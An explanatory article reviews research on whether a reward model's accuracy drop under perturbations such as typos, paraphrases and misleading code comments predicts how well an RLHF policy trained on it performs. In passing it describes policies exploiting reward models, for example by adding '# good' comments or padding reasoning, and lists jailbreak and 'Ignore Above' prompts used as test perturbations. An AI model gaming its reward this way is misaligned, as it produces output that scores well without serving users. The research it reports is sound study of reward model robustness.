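# Does a reward model's accuracy drop under input perturbation predict how well the policy trained on it performs?

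## Reward models, input perturbations and the prediction being tested

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a response to a prompt, and the score estimates how much people would like that response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model to train a large language model to produce responses with high scores. The language model being trained is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. The policy generates far more responses during training than people could grade, so the reward model grades them instead.

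A typo in the question or a paraphrase of the answers can reverse which answer a reward model scores higher, even though the better answer hasn't changed. Researchers call such edits perturbations, and they can measure how much accuracy a reward model loses under them. That measurement would be more useful to developers if it also predicted how well the policy trained on the reward model will perform. In the most direct test, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy change and policy results across ten reward models.

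### From a human label to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written responses. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model on their choices. Finally, they train the policy against the reward model. The method uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

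*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered reward model inputs, includes a pair of responses that can serve as an example throughout. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The label marks the first as preferred, presumably because it names two animals, as asked, and the other names three.

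Most reward models learn from such labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r_w for the score of the preferred ("winning") response and r_l for the score of the rejected ("losing") one. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers the winning response:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

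The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over all the human labels. In practice, developers build the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number.

The difference r_w − r_l is the reward margin, and the sigmoid of the margin is the preference confidence. Suppose a reward model scores "Dolphin and shark." at 1.5 and the other response at 0.3. The margin is 1.2, and the preference confidence is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same confidence because the formula uses only the difference. Human comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and a score of 1.5 can only be interpreted relative to another score.

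The usual algorithm for training the policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones in small steps. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, so that training aims to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the two policies have moved apart, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the exact solution to this problem, which Liu and colleagues set out, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ = 1 and a margin of 1.2, the odds of "Dolphin and shark." against its rival grow by a factor of e^1.2, about 3.3. With a margin of −0.3,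 they would shrink by about a quarter. PPO only approximates this solution, but the formula shows that the reward model affects the policy only through the sign and size of the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training. The developer draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score; Wu and colleagues used n = 64. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used a lighter training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the starting model, used the reward model to pick a chosen and a rejected response, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs.

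The reward model's own scores are not a suitable measure of how good the trained policy is, because training has pushed those scores up. Instead, a judge, either a person or a strong language model, usually compares two policies' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response. For example, if the trained policy wins on 60 of 100 prompts against the model it started from, its win rate against that model is 60%.

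### What a perturbation does to the scores

Perturbations can change the prompt or the responses. In the example, typos from neighbouring keys turn the prompt into a request for animals that live "on the pcean". A paraphrase turns the preferred response into "Shark and dolphin." and the rejected one into "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." Wu and colleagues apply each change to the prompt and responses together. Zang and colleagues use different changes for each. They put typos, stray punctuation and irrelevant web links in prompts, and synonyms, translations and new formatting in responses, reasoning that a well-tuned language model rarely makes typos.

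The table continues the example with invented scores.

| Version of the pair | r_w | r_l | Reward margin | Preference confidence | Correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Typo in the prompt | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Paraphrased responses | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.43 | No |

Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which r_w is greater than r_l. It records only the last column. The accuracy drop is ranking accuracy on the original pairs minus ranking accuracy on the perturbed pairs. A reward model that correctly ranks 900 of 1,000 original pairs and 780 of the perturbed ones has an accuracy drop of 12 percentage points.

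Wu and colleagues look at rankings because it is hard to make a perturbed answer exactly equivalent to the original. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could fairly find the result uglier and score it lower. If both answers in a pair get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

That argument holds only if the perturbation treats the two responses alike, and automatic rewriting does not always do so. In one example from *Reward Auditor*, the original response correctly works out that the 23rd of a month beginning on a Monday is a Tuesday. The longer version, which should differ only in length and structure, says Wednesday. In another example, a response calls the Danish dish flæskesteg roast beef, and the version with synonyms removes that error by calling it roasted pork belly. A reward model should change its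 scores in such cases, so part of any measured accuracy drop may reflect faulty test pairs. Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks of their machine-written variants and acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee of equivalence.

### The prediction

The prediction is that policies trained on reward models with larger accuracy drops will perform worse. To test this, one would measure the accuracy drop of several reward models on the same pairs under the same perturbation. One would then train a policy on each reward model, using the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, and measure how well each policy performs.

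The prediction has a plausible mechanism. Preference datasets are usually small because human labels cost money, and a reward model can learn accidental features of the preferred responses, such as length or formatting style. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy in training will exploit such features, so its reward will rise while its quality falls. A large drop in accuracy when inputs are reworded suggests that the reward model depends on surface features, so it should also predict a worse policy.

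The mechanism is more convincing for perturbed responses than for perturbed prompts. The policy generates the responses, so training can steer it towards whatever wording the reward model overrates. The policy has no control over typos in prompts, which affect training only if they occur in the training prompts and change the scores of some responses more than others.

There are also reasons to doubt the prediction as a whole. A reward model that scores at random ranks half the pairs correctly both before and after a perturbation, so its accuracy drop is zero even though it is useless for training. Because the drop leaves out the starting accuracy, using it to compare reward models of very different accuracy could mislead. Liu and colleagues stress that training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, perturbed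 or not, may be a poor measure of accuracy on the responses the policy ends up producing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no harm to training and a few even help.

The prediction is about differences between reward models. Whether a developer would get a better policy by reducing a given reward model's accuracy drop is a separate, causal question. Reducing the drop could improve the policy even if the drop were a poor guide to choosing among existing reward models.

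### Three meanings of a worse policy

Experiments in this area measure policies in ways that are easy to confuse.

Developers usually care about absolute quality, which places every policy on one scale. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with nine different reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. They collected 12,190 votes and converted them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, applied here to policies instead of responses. The starting model was also included and scored 1178, while the nine trained policies ranged from 1172 to 1216. The scores therefore show which reward models improved on the starting model as well as which did better than others.

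Head-to-head quality compares the policies of two particular reward models. Wu and colleagues measured it by having a language model compare outputs selected by a robustness-trained reward model with outputs selected by an ordinary one. A win rate above 50% shows that one reward model served better than the other, but not whether either was good. They also compared the robust reward model's outputs with those of the model before alignment, which addressed that question for the robust one.

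For each reward model, Zang and colleagues measured the loss from perturbed training by comparing two policies trained with that model. They trained one on clean data and the other in an environment full of perturbations, then recorded the second policy's win rate against the first. This win rate measures how much perturbations harm training with a given reward model, not how good the resulting policies are. A reward model with an excellent clean policy and a slightly worse perturbed policy might have a win rate of 45%, while one whose two policies are equally bad would have a win rate of 50%. The second reward model scores higher, but no developer would choose it over the first. A predictor that works for this measure may therefore fail for absolute quality.

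### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Studies of this kind usually report a correlation coefficient, and the one that matters most here is Spearman's. It uses only the order of the values. Suppose five reward models have these accuracy drops, and their policies have these win rates against a common opponent:

| Reward model | Accuracy drop (points) | Rank of drop | Policy win rate | Rank of win rate | Difference in ranks |
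|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 62% | 4 | −3 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 66% | 5 | −3 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 58% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 51% | 1 | 3 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 54% | 2 | 3 |

With no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of reward models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S = 36 and n = 5, which gives 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. A value of −1 would mean that the order of the drops is exactly the reverse of the order of the win rates, which is the ideal case for the prediction. A value near 0 would mean that the two orders are barely related. If E's accuracy drop were 60 points instead of 20, the coefficient would not change.

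Five reward models is a very small sample. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, 16 of the 120 possible orders would give a coefficient of 0.8 or above, or −0.8 or below. The p-value is therefore 0.13, which is not significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. A single policy can also change the coefficient a lot. If B's win rate were 50% instead of 66%, the coefficient would be −0.3.

### Why a cheap predictor would be useful

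A researcher can measure an accuracy drop without a policy by running the reward model on a few thousand pairs before and after perturbing them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark, covers more than 100 reward models.

Frick and colleagues call the full procedure of training and evaluating policies "prohibitively expensive" and for that reason tested only nine reward models, even though they used DPO, one of the simpler methods. They had to generate 128,000 responses, train nine policies and collect votes for six days. PPO takes more compute per policy because the policy must keep generating new responses as it changes, and Zang and colleagues' design requires two policies for every reward model.

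Judging a reward model by training a policy on it is not fully reliable either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of evaluation as noisy and dependent on the choice of algorithm, network, amount of compute and other settings. *RewardBench 2* reports that a policy can perform much worse when its reward model comes from a different family of base models than the policy does, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score may be the wrong choice for a particular policy. No single number for a reward model, including its accuracy drop, can capture this mismatch, so at best it can predict how policies rank within one training setup.

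## reWordBench: how far accuracy falls, and what a more robust reward model gives the policy

reWordBench supplies accuracy drops for ten leading reward models under 28 perturbations. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to have smaller drops and tested it on a policy's outputs. Their work therefore connects accuracy drops to policy results, but through a comparison of only two reward models.

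### The 28 perturbations

The test pairs come from RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It has four categories: Chat (ordinary conversation), Chat Hard (subtler differences between responses), Safety (where the better response often declines a harmful request) and Reasoning (mathematics and code). Leading reward models had reached 95% accuracy on it, which Wu and colleagues suspected was partly due to overfitting.

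Nine of the perturbations are "controlled", meaning they follow a fixed template. Some add quotation marks, a random web link or a meaningless string such as "and true is true". One, called Ignore Above, puts a copy of the preferred response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. Another encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and explains the cipher to the reward model.

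Ten "naturalistic" perturbations imitate noise that could appear in a reward model's inputs in real use. They include paraphrases by a language model, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, several kinds of typo, and homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters.

The last nine perturbations are "domain-targeted". Four apply to Python code, one applies to mathematics, and four wrap a harmful request in a "jailbreak" prompt, a text designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. The mathematics perturbation, Swap Format, exchanges two answer formats that accidentally distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The preferred response always puts the final answer in a box, and the rejected one always puts it under a "# Answer" heading, so a reward model could rank these pairs well by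 looking for the box.

Wu and colleagues took their ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven give each response a score. The other three are language models that take both responses as input and pick the better one. The table gives the smallest and largest accuracy drops among the ten models for selected perturbations. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Perturbation | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Models below 50% afterwards |
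|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around every text | −3.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | −6.0 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 7.9 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Homoglyphs | 19.8 | 39.0 | 0 |
| Swap Format | −0.9 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Ignore Above | 2.7 | 42.8 | 1 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 4.7 | 64.3 | 1 |
| One of the jailbreak prompts | −8.4 | 82.4 | 2 |
| Misleading code comments | 34.8 | 86.0 | 8 |

The misleading comments lower accuracy the most. This perturbation adds "# bad" after every line of the preferred program and "# good" after every line of the rejected one. The accuracy of a reward model with 3 billion parameters falls from 96.3% to 10.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy this low means the model's scores follow the comments instead of the code.

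These drops could affect a policy differently. If a "# good" comment raises the score of any program, a policy in training can learn to write such comments, but it can't control whether its prompts are in Rot-13. An average over all 28 perturbations mixes weaknesses that a policy could exploit with ones it would never encounter.

Robustness did not clearly depend on model size or on whether a model scores responses or names the better one. GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues added in the published version, lost only 9 points of accuracy to homoglyphs but 30 to the misleading comments. Among the seven models that give scores, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 perturbations. Some perturbations changed the scores a lot but barely changed accuracy, an effect that a measure based on confidence can detect and ranking accuracy cannot.

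### How a drop depends on its starting point

A reward model with 95% accuracy can lose 45 points before it reaches chance, while one with 65% can lose only 15. Suppose the first falls to 75% and the second to 55%. The first has the larger drop, 20 points against 10, but it has lost a smaller share of its advantage over guessing (44% against 67%) and still ranks far more pairs correctly.

Wu and colleagues' results contain a real case. The next table averages their figures over the ten naturalistic perturbations.

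| Reward model | Original accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 1.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 77.9% | 6.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 91.8% | 83.9% | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 79.8% | 9.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 80.7% | 9.8 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 90.7% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
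| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90.2% | 78.9% | 11.3 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 88.2% | 76.6% | 11.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.9% | 76.4% | 13.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83.0% | 68.3% | 14.7 |

A developer who chose the reward model with the smallest accuracy drop would pick QRM, which has the lowest original accuracy of the ten and the second lowest perturbed accuracy. Its accuracy rises under typos, and by 12.9 points when meaningless strings follow the texts. Its original accuracy is oddly low for a model from the top of the leaderboard, so the way Wu and colleagues ran it may be partly responsible. Either way, choosing by the drop can favor a model with low accuracy.

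Across the ten models, original accuracy is almost unrelated to the size of the drop, with a Spearman correlation of 0.04. The Gemma-based Skywork model, for example, has the second lowest original accuracy and the largest drop. The correlation between original and perturbed accuracy is 0.87, so ranking the models by perturbed accuracy gives mostly the same order as the original benchmark. Ranking them by drop gives a different order, which makes the drop potentially more informative but also easier to misread, as the QRM case shows.

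### Process reward models

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. In *EST-PRM*, they tested five such models on 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning. To include wrong chains, they had a language model insert plausible errors into half of the chains they generated. They then perturbed the chains by adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, and inserting phrases such as "clearly", none of which should change whether the final answer is correct.

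They measured quality by the Pearson correlation between a chain's score and its correctness. Pearson's coefficient also runs from −1 to 1 but uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. The inserted phrases had little effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. The other two perturbations had larger effects:

| Process reward model | Original chains | With redundant steps | With reordered steps |
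|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.345 | 0.399 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.346 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.253 | 0.229 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 0.159 | 0.114 |

The models' ranking depends on the perturbation. The Qwen model is best on the original chains, but the Skywork model overtakes it when the chains contain redundant steps. With reordering, the Skywork model falls to third place.

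RLHFlow-PRM would look the most robust if one considered only the fall in correlation, because its correlation rises under both perturbations. Shihab and colleagues put this down to its low starting value, which leaves little signal to lose. Their analysis also explains why the starting value matters. Suppose that a perturbation adds random noise to the scores, unrelated both to the original scores and to correctness. The new correlation is then

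ρ′ = ρ × σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where ρ is the original correlation, σ_S the standard deviation of the original scores and σ_η that of the noise. If the noise varies as much as the scores do, every correlation shrinks to 71% of its original value. A model that starts at 0.40 loses 0.12, and one that starts at 0.10 loses only 0.03, although the perturbation has disturbed both to the same degree.

Redundant steps also raised many scores. Under the Qwen model, 47.6% of the chains gained more than 10%, compared with 11.8% under the Skywork model. A policy could exploit this by padding its reasoning, but Shihab and colleagues trained no policies, so whether one would do so remains open.

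### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the accuracy drop by changing how a reward model learns. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains human ratings of individual responses, so the reward model learns to predict a rating s instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response y into a new version ỹ, and minimised the average of

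(RM(x, y) − s)² + α (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

RM(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x. The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating. The second is a regulariser, an extra penalty that steers what the model learns. It penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, and its weight, α, is 10 in the main experiments. If the rating is 3 and the reward model gives 2.8 to the original and 2.0 to the paraphrase, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4, so nearly all of the loss comes from the difference between the two scores.

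For comparison, they trained a second model by data augmentation, which treats each paraphrase as one more response with the same rating. They trained a third, standard model without paraphrases. The last two columns of the table show the accuracy drop under paraphrasing and under the other perturbations separately.

| Category | Reward model | Original pairs | Perturbed pairs | Drop (points) | Other perturbations | Paraphrase only |
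|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Augmented | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 17.1 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmented | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
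| Safety | Augmented | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Augmented | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 16.6 | 5.5 |

The regularised model has the smallest accuracy drop in every category. On Chat Hard, it drops 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for the standard model. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original inputs, which is down 4.2 points, while accuracy on the perturbed inputs is up 3.6. The regularised model is still more robust on Chat Hard, where it loses 53% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 80% for the standard model.

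On Safety, the regularised model is less accurate than the standard one on both the original and the perturbed pairs. Its drop is smaller only because regularisation lowers original accuracy more than perturbed accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples. They also warn that robustness should be considered alongside a measure of quality, and they prefer perturbed accuracy for that purpose.

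The training carries over surprisingly well to perturbations the model never saw. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing hardly changes, but the drop under the other perturbations shrinks by nearly half. Under Ignore Above, the clearest example, accuracy falls from 85.5% to 28.2% with α = 0, from 82.6% to 65.8% with α = 10, and from 80.2% to 72.0% with α = 20.

The regulariser's penalty for paraphrases would be zero if the reward model gave every response the same score, and only the rating term discourages this. A large α could therefore also make the reward model less sensitive to real differences in quality, which would fit the lower original accuracy in all four categories.

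### Did the policy's outputs improve?

Wu and colleagues next compared how well the regularised and standard reward models improved a language model. The reward models and the policy all started from the same Llama 3 model, which the RLHFlow project had fine-tuned on instructions.

The researchers produced outputs in three ways. The first two used best-of-n sampling, with 64 responses per prompt from the starting model. One used prompts from RewardBench, and the other used the first 3,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset for training language models. In the third, which they call RAFT, they fine-tuned the starting model on the best of 64 responses to each UltraFeedback training prompt, then drew a single response from the fine-tuned model for each RewardBench prompt.

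The March 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, and the published version adds Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Under both judges and in all three settings, the regularised reward model's outputs beat the standard one's more often than they lost, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Some comparisons were ties because the two outputs were identical. The regularised model's outputs also won 60% to 80% of comparisons with the starting model's own outputs, so using it was better than using no reward model.

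With about 3,000 prompts per setting, chance in the choice of prompts could not plausibly turn an even contest into a 59% win rate. A bias in the judge could. Language model judges tend to favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (the word fragments that language models process), leaving out identical responses. The regularised model's win rates were then:

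| Setting | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
| RAFT, RewardBench prompts | 52% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage persists overall. The Llama column supports this, but the Qwen column averages about 50%, or no advantage. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly 6 to 10 percentage points, and the Qwen results don't rule out a modest benefit. The Llama judge is also the model that wrote the training paraphrases. If the regularised reward model learned to favour that model's wording, the Llama judge might prefer its choices for reasons unrelated to quality.

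The main result, if accepted, is evidence against using original accuracy to predict how well the policy performs. The standard reward model was more accurate on the original pairs in every category, yet it selected worse outputs. The accuracy drop correctly identifies the better reward model, but so does perturbed accuracy in every category except Safety, and the experiment cannot show which of the two measures is the better predictor. With only two reward models, a random guess would be right half the time. The augmented model has an intermediate drop and would have made a useful third case, but Wu and colleagues did not include it in this comparison.

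The result also doesn't establish that the smaller drop caused the improvement. The regularised model was trained on extra text, and the penalty could have changed how it scores quality in ways that no perturbation test measures. The penalty may also have narrowed the spread of scores, but that can't explain the improvement, because best-of-n sampling and RAFT use only the order of the scores. PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores, so the same reward model might behave differently there. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies another kind of robustness training and also measures it on reWordBench.

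The experiment also does little to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Best-of-n sampling chooses among 64 responses from the starting model, and RAFT trained the policy on such choices only once. Wu and colleagues tried repeating the RAFT cycle and saw no substantial gain. They expected other training methods to give similar results but did not test any. If the mechanism behind the prediction is right, a reward model with a small accuracy drop should help most in PPO, where the policy can move further from its starting point.

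## Reward Auditor's measure: how confidence can fall while accuracy stays the same

Zang and colleagues designed Reward Auditor, their test for reward models, to measure preference confidence instead of ranking accuracy, because confidence changes whenever the reward margin does. A reward model can keep ranking responses correctly while its margins shrink almost to zero. Its rankings can also flip while its confidence barely changes.

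### Two worked examples

Suppose a perturbation changes a reward model's margins on five test pairs as follows.

| Pair | Original margin | Perturbed margin | Original confidence | Perturbed confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.550 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.525 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.525 | 0.165 |
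| 5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.023 |
| Mean | | | 0.699 | 0.506 | 0.194 |

The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly both before and after the perturbation, so accuracy stays at 80% and the accuracy drop is zero. Mean confidence falls from about 0.70 to 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of a random guess. Training on the perturbed rewards would still favor the better response, but much more weakly. With τ = 1, the exact solution to the training problem multiplies the odds of the better response by about 7.4 at the original margin of 2.0, but by only 1.35 at the perturbed margin of 0.3. Smaller reward differences can also slow the policy's learning.

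If a perturbation changes another reward model's margin from 0.05 to −0.05 on every pair, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, while mean confidence falls only from 0.512 to 0.488. With τ = 1, training would multiply the odds of the better response by 1.05 before the perturbation and 0.95 after it, so the policy would change little in either case. Best-of-n sampling depends only on which response scores higher, so after the perturbation it would pick the worse response from every pair.

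Margins this small do occur. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat that differ in one word. The correct description, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48, and the wrong one, which mentions quantum entanglement, scored 4.47. Ranking accuracy counts this pair as correct, but would count it as wrong if a perturbation raised the second score by 0.02.

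### How the test works

For every test pair, Reward Auditor subtracts the perturbed confidence from the original confidence. Comparing each pair with itself keeps differences in difficulty between pairs from obscuring the effect. The null hypothesis is that the perturbation leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged, and the alternative is that it shifts it downward. A perturbation that raises confidence therefore counts the same as one with no effect. Zang and colleagues defend this one-sided test by saying they are looking only for weaknesses.

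The test uses two statistics, where N is the number of pairs:

effect size = mean fall / standard deviation of the falls

t = effect size × √N

In the first example, the mean fall is 0.194 and the standard deviation is 0.110. The effect size is therefore 1.76, and t is 3.94.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a t this large. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each fall could just as easily have been a rise of the same size. The test flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of these repetitions give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

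p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Five pairs have 32 possible sign patterns. All five differences in the example are falls, so only the original pattern gives a t of 3.94. The p-value will therefore be close to 1/32, or 0.03. Adding one to c and B counts the real data as one of the permutations. Without this, a test with 100 permutations and a threshold of 0.05 would give a false alarm 5.9% of the time.

Zang and colleagues chose the permutation test because the falls often did not follow a normal distribution, which an ordinary t-test assumes. They compared both tests with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume normality. The permutation test's p-values correlated with Wilcoxon's at above 0.85 under all ten perturbations, while the t-test's correlation was as low as −0.02. This gap is surprisingly large, because the permutation test and the t-test normally give similar p-values with more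 than 100 pairs. A two-sided t-test could explain the gap, since it would treat rises and falls alike.

A statistically significant fall can still be too small to matter, so the method includes a tolerance margin, m. Zang and colleagues define a reward model as suitable for a perturbation if its mean confidence falls by no more than m. But their decision rule compares m with the effect size, which is a different quantity. A reward model fails if its p-value is below the threshold and its effect size is above m. They report suitability risk as the effect size, marked with one, two or three stars for p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively.

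Testing ten perturbations also creates more chances for a false alarm. If none of the ten had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the ten p-values are no greater than 0.05 × k/10, and counts the results within that limit as significant. For k = 4, the limit is 0.02. Zang and colleagues divide the limit by a weight, the estimated probability that a perturbation has no effect, so a weight of 0.5 would double the limit to 0.04. The group of perturbations that seems more harmful gets a lower weight, which makes falls in confidence easier to detect there.

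### The audit of 26 reward models

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench and reported the most detail on its chat subset, which has 129 prompts. GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, and Liu, Yao and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors into the rejected ones. Human annotators then checked both. The table summarizes the chat results for each perturbation, with the effect size averaged over all 26 models.

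| Perturbation | Text changed | Models with a significant fall | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.04 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.03 |
| Meaningless username | Prompt | 12 | 0.15 |
| Meaningless web link | Prompt | 13 | 0.17 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 | 0.14 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 | 0.03 |
| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 | 0.10 |
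| Synonyms | Responses | 20 | 0.24 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 | 0.38 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown together | Responses | 11 | 0.15 |

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 reward models fail on both prompt and response changes, but their detailed results show significant falls on both for only 15 models, and on at least one for 22.

Changes to responses significantly lowered confidence in 51% of tests, compared with 32% for changes to prompts. Synonyms and translation account for the whole difference, since the figure for the other three response changes is 31%. Oddly, translation alone lowered confidence more than translation combined with expansion and Markdown. Expansion alone raised confidence for half of the models, perhaps because it changed the content of the responses as well as their length.

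Four reward models had no significant falls in confidence on the chat subset. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also had none on RewardBench's chat pairs, which Zang and colleagues tested too. But it had the largest average accuracy drop of the ten models in reWordBench. The two studies used different perturbations, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer could reach opposite conclusions about this model depending on which study they read.

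The results also vary widely between RM-Bench's subsets. Each subset involves 260 tests, one for each combination of reward model and perturbation.

| Subset | Test prompts | Tests with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 107 |
| Code | 228 | 16 |
| Math | 529 | 28 |
| Safety, where the better response answers | 157 | 113 |
| Safety, where the better response refuses | 284 | 90 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones. But the chat subset is hardly subjective, because its rejected responses contain verified factual errors. The low counts for math and code are not due to a lack of data, since those subsets have more prompts, which makes small falls easier to detect. Low initial confidence may partly explain them, because a reward model that can't tell right from wrong code has little confidence to lose.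 This is plausible because RM-Bench is difficult. Even Nemotron-340B-Reward, a very large model, scored only 69.5% overall.

The safety results suggest that some falls in confidence reflect a shift in preference between refusing and answering. For internlm2-1_8b-reward, all ten perturbations significantly lowered confidence when the better response was a refusal. When the better response was an answer, none did, and eight raised it. The simplest explanation is that perturbing the input shifts this model's preference towards answering. URM-LLaMa-3-8B shows roughly the opposite pattern. A reward model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on whether the test uses safety prompts that should be refused or answered, even if the perturbation has the same effect on its scores in both cases.

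Vulnerability to prompt changes also correlates only moderately with vulnerability to response changes on the chat subset (0.47), although the correlation reaches 0.90 on the refusal subset. A developer who tested only typos and web links would therefore learn rather little about how a reward model handles reworded chat responses.

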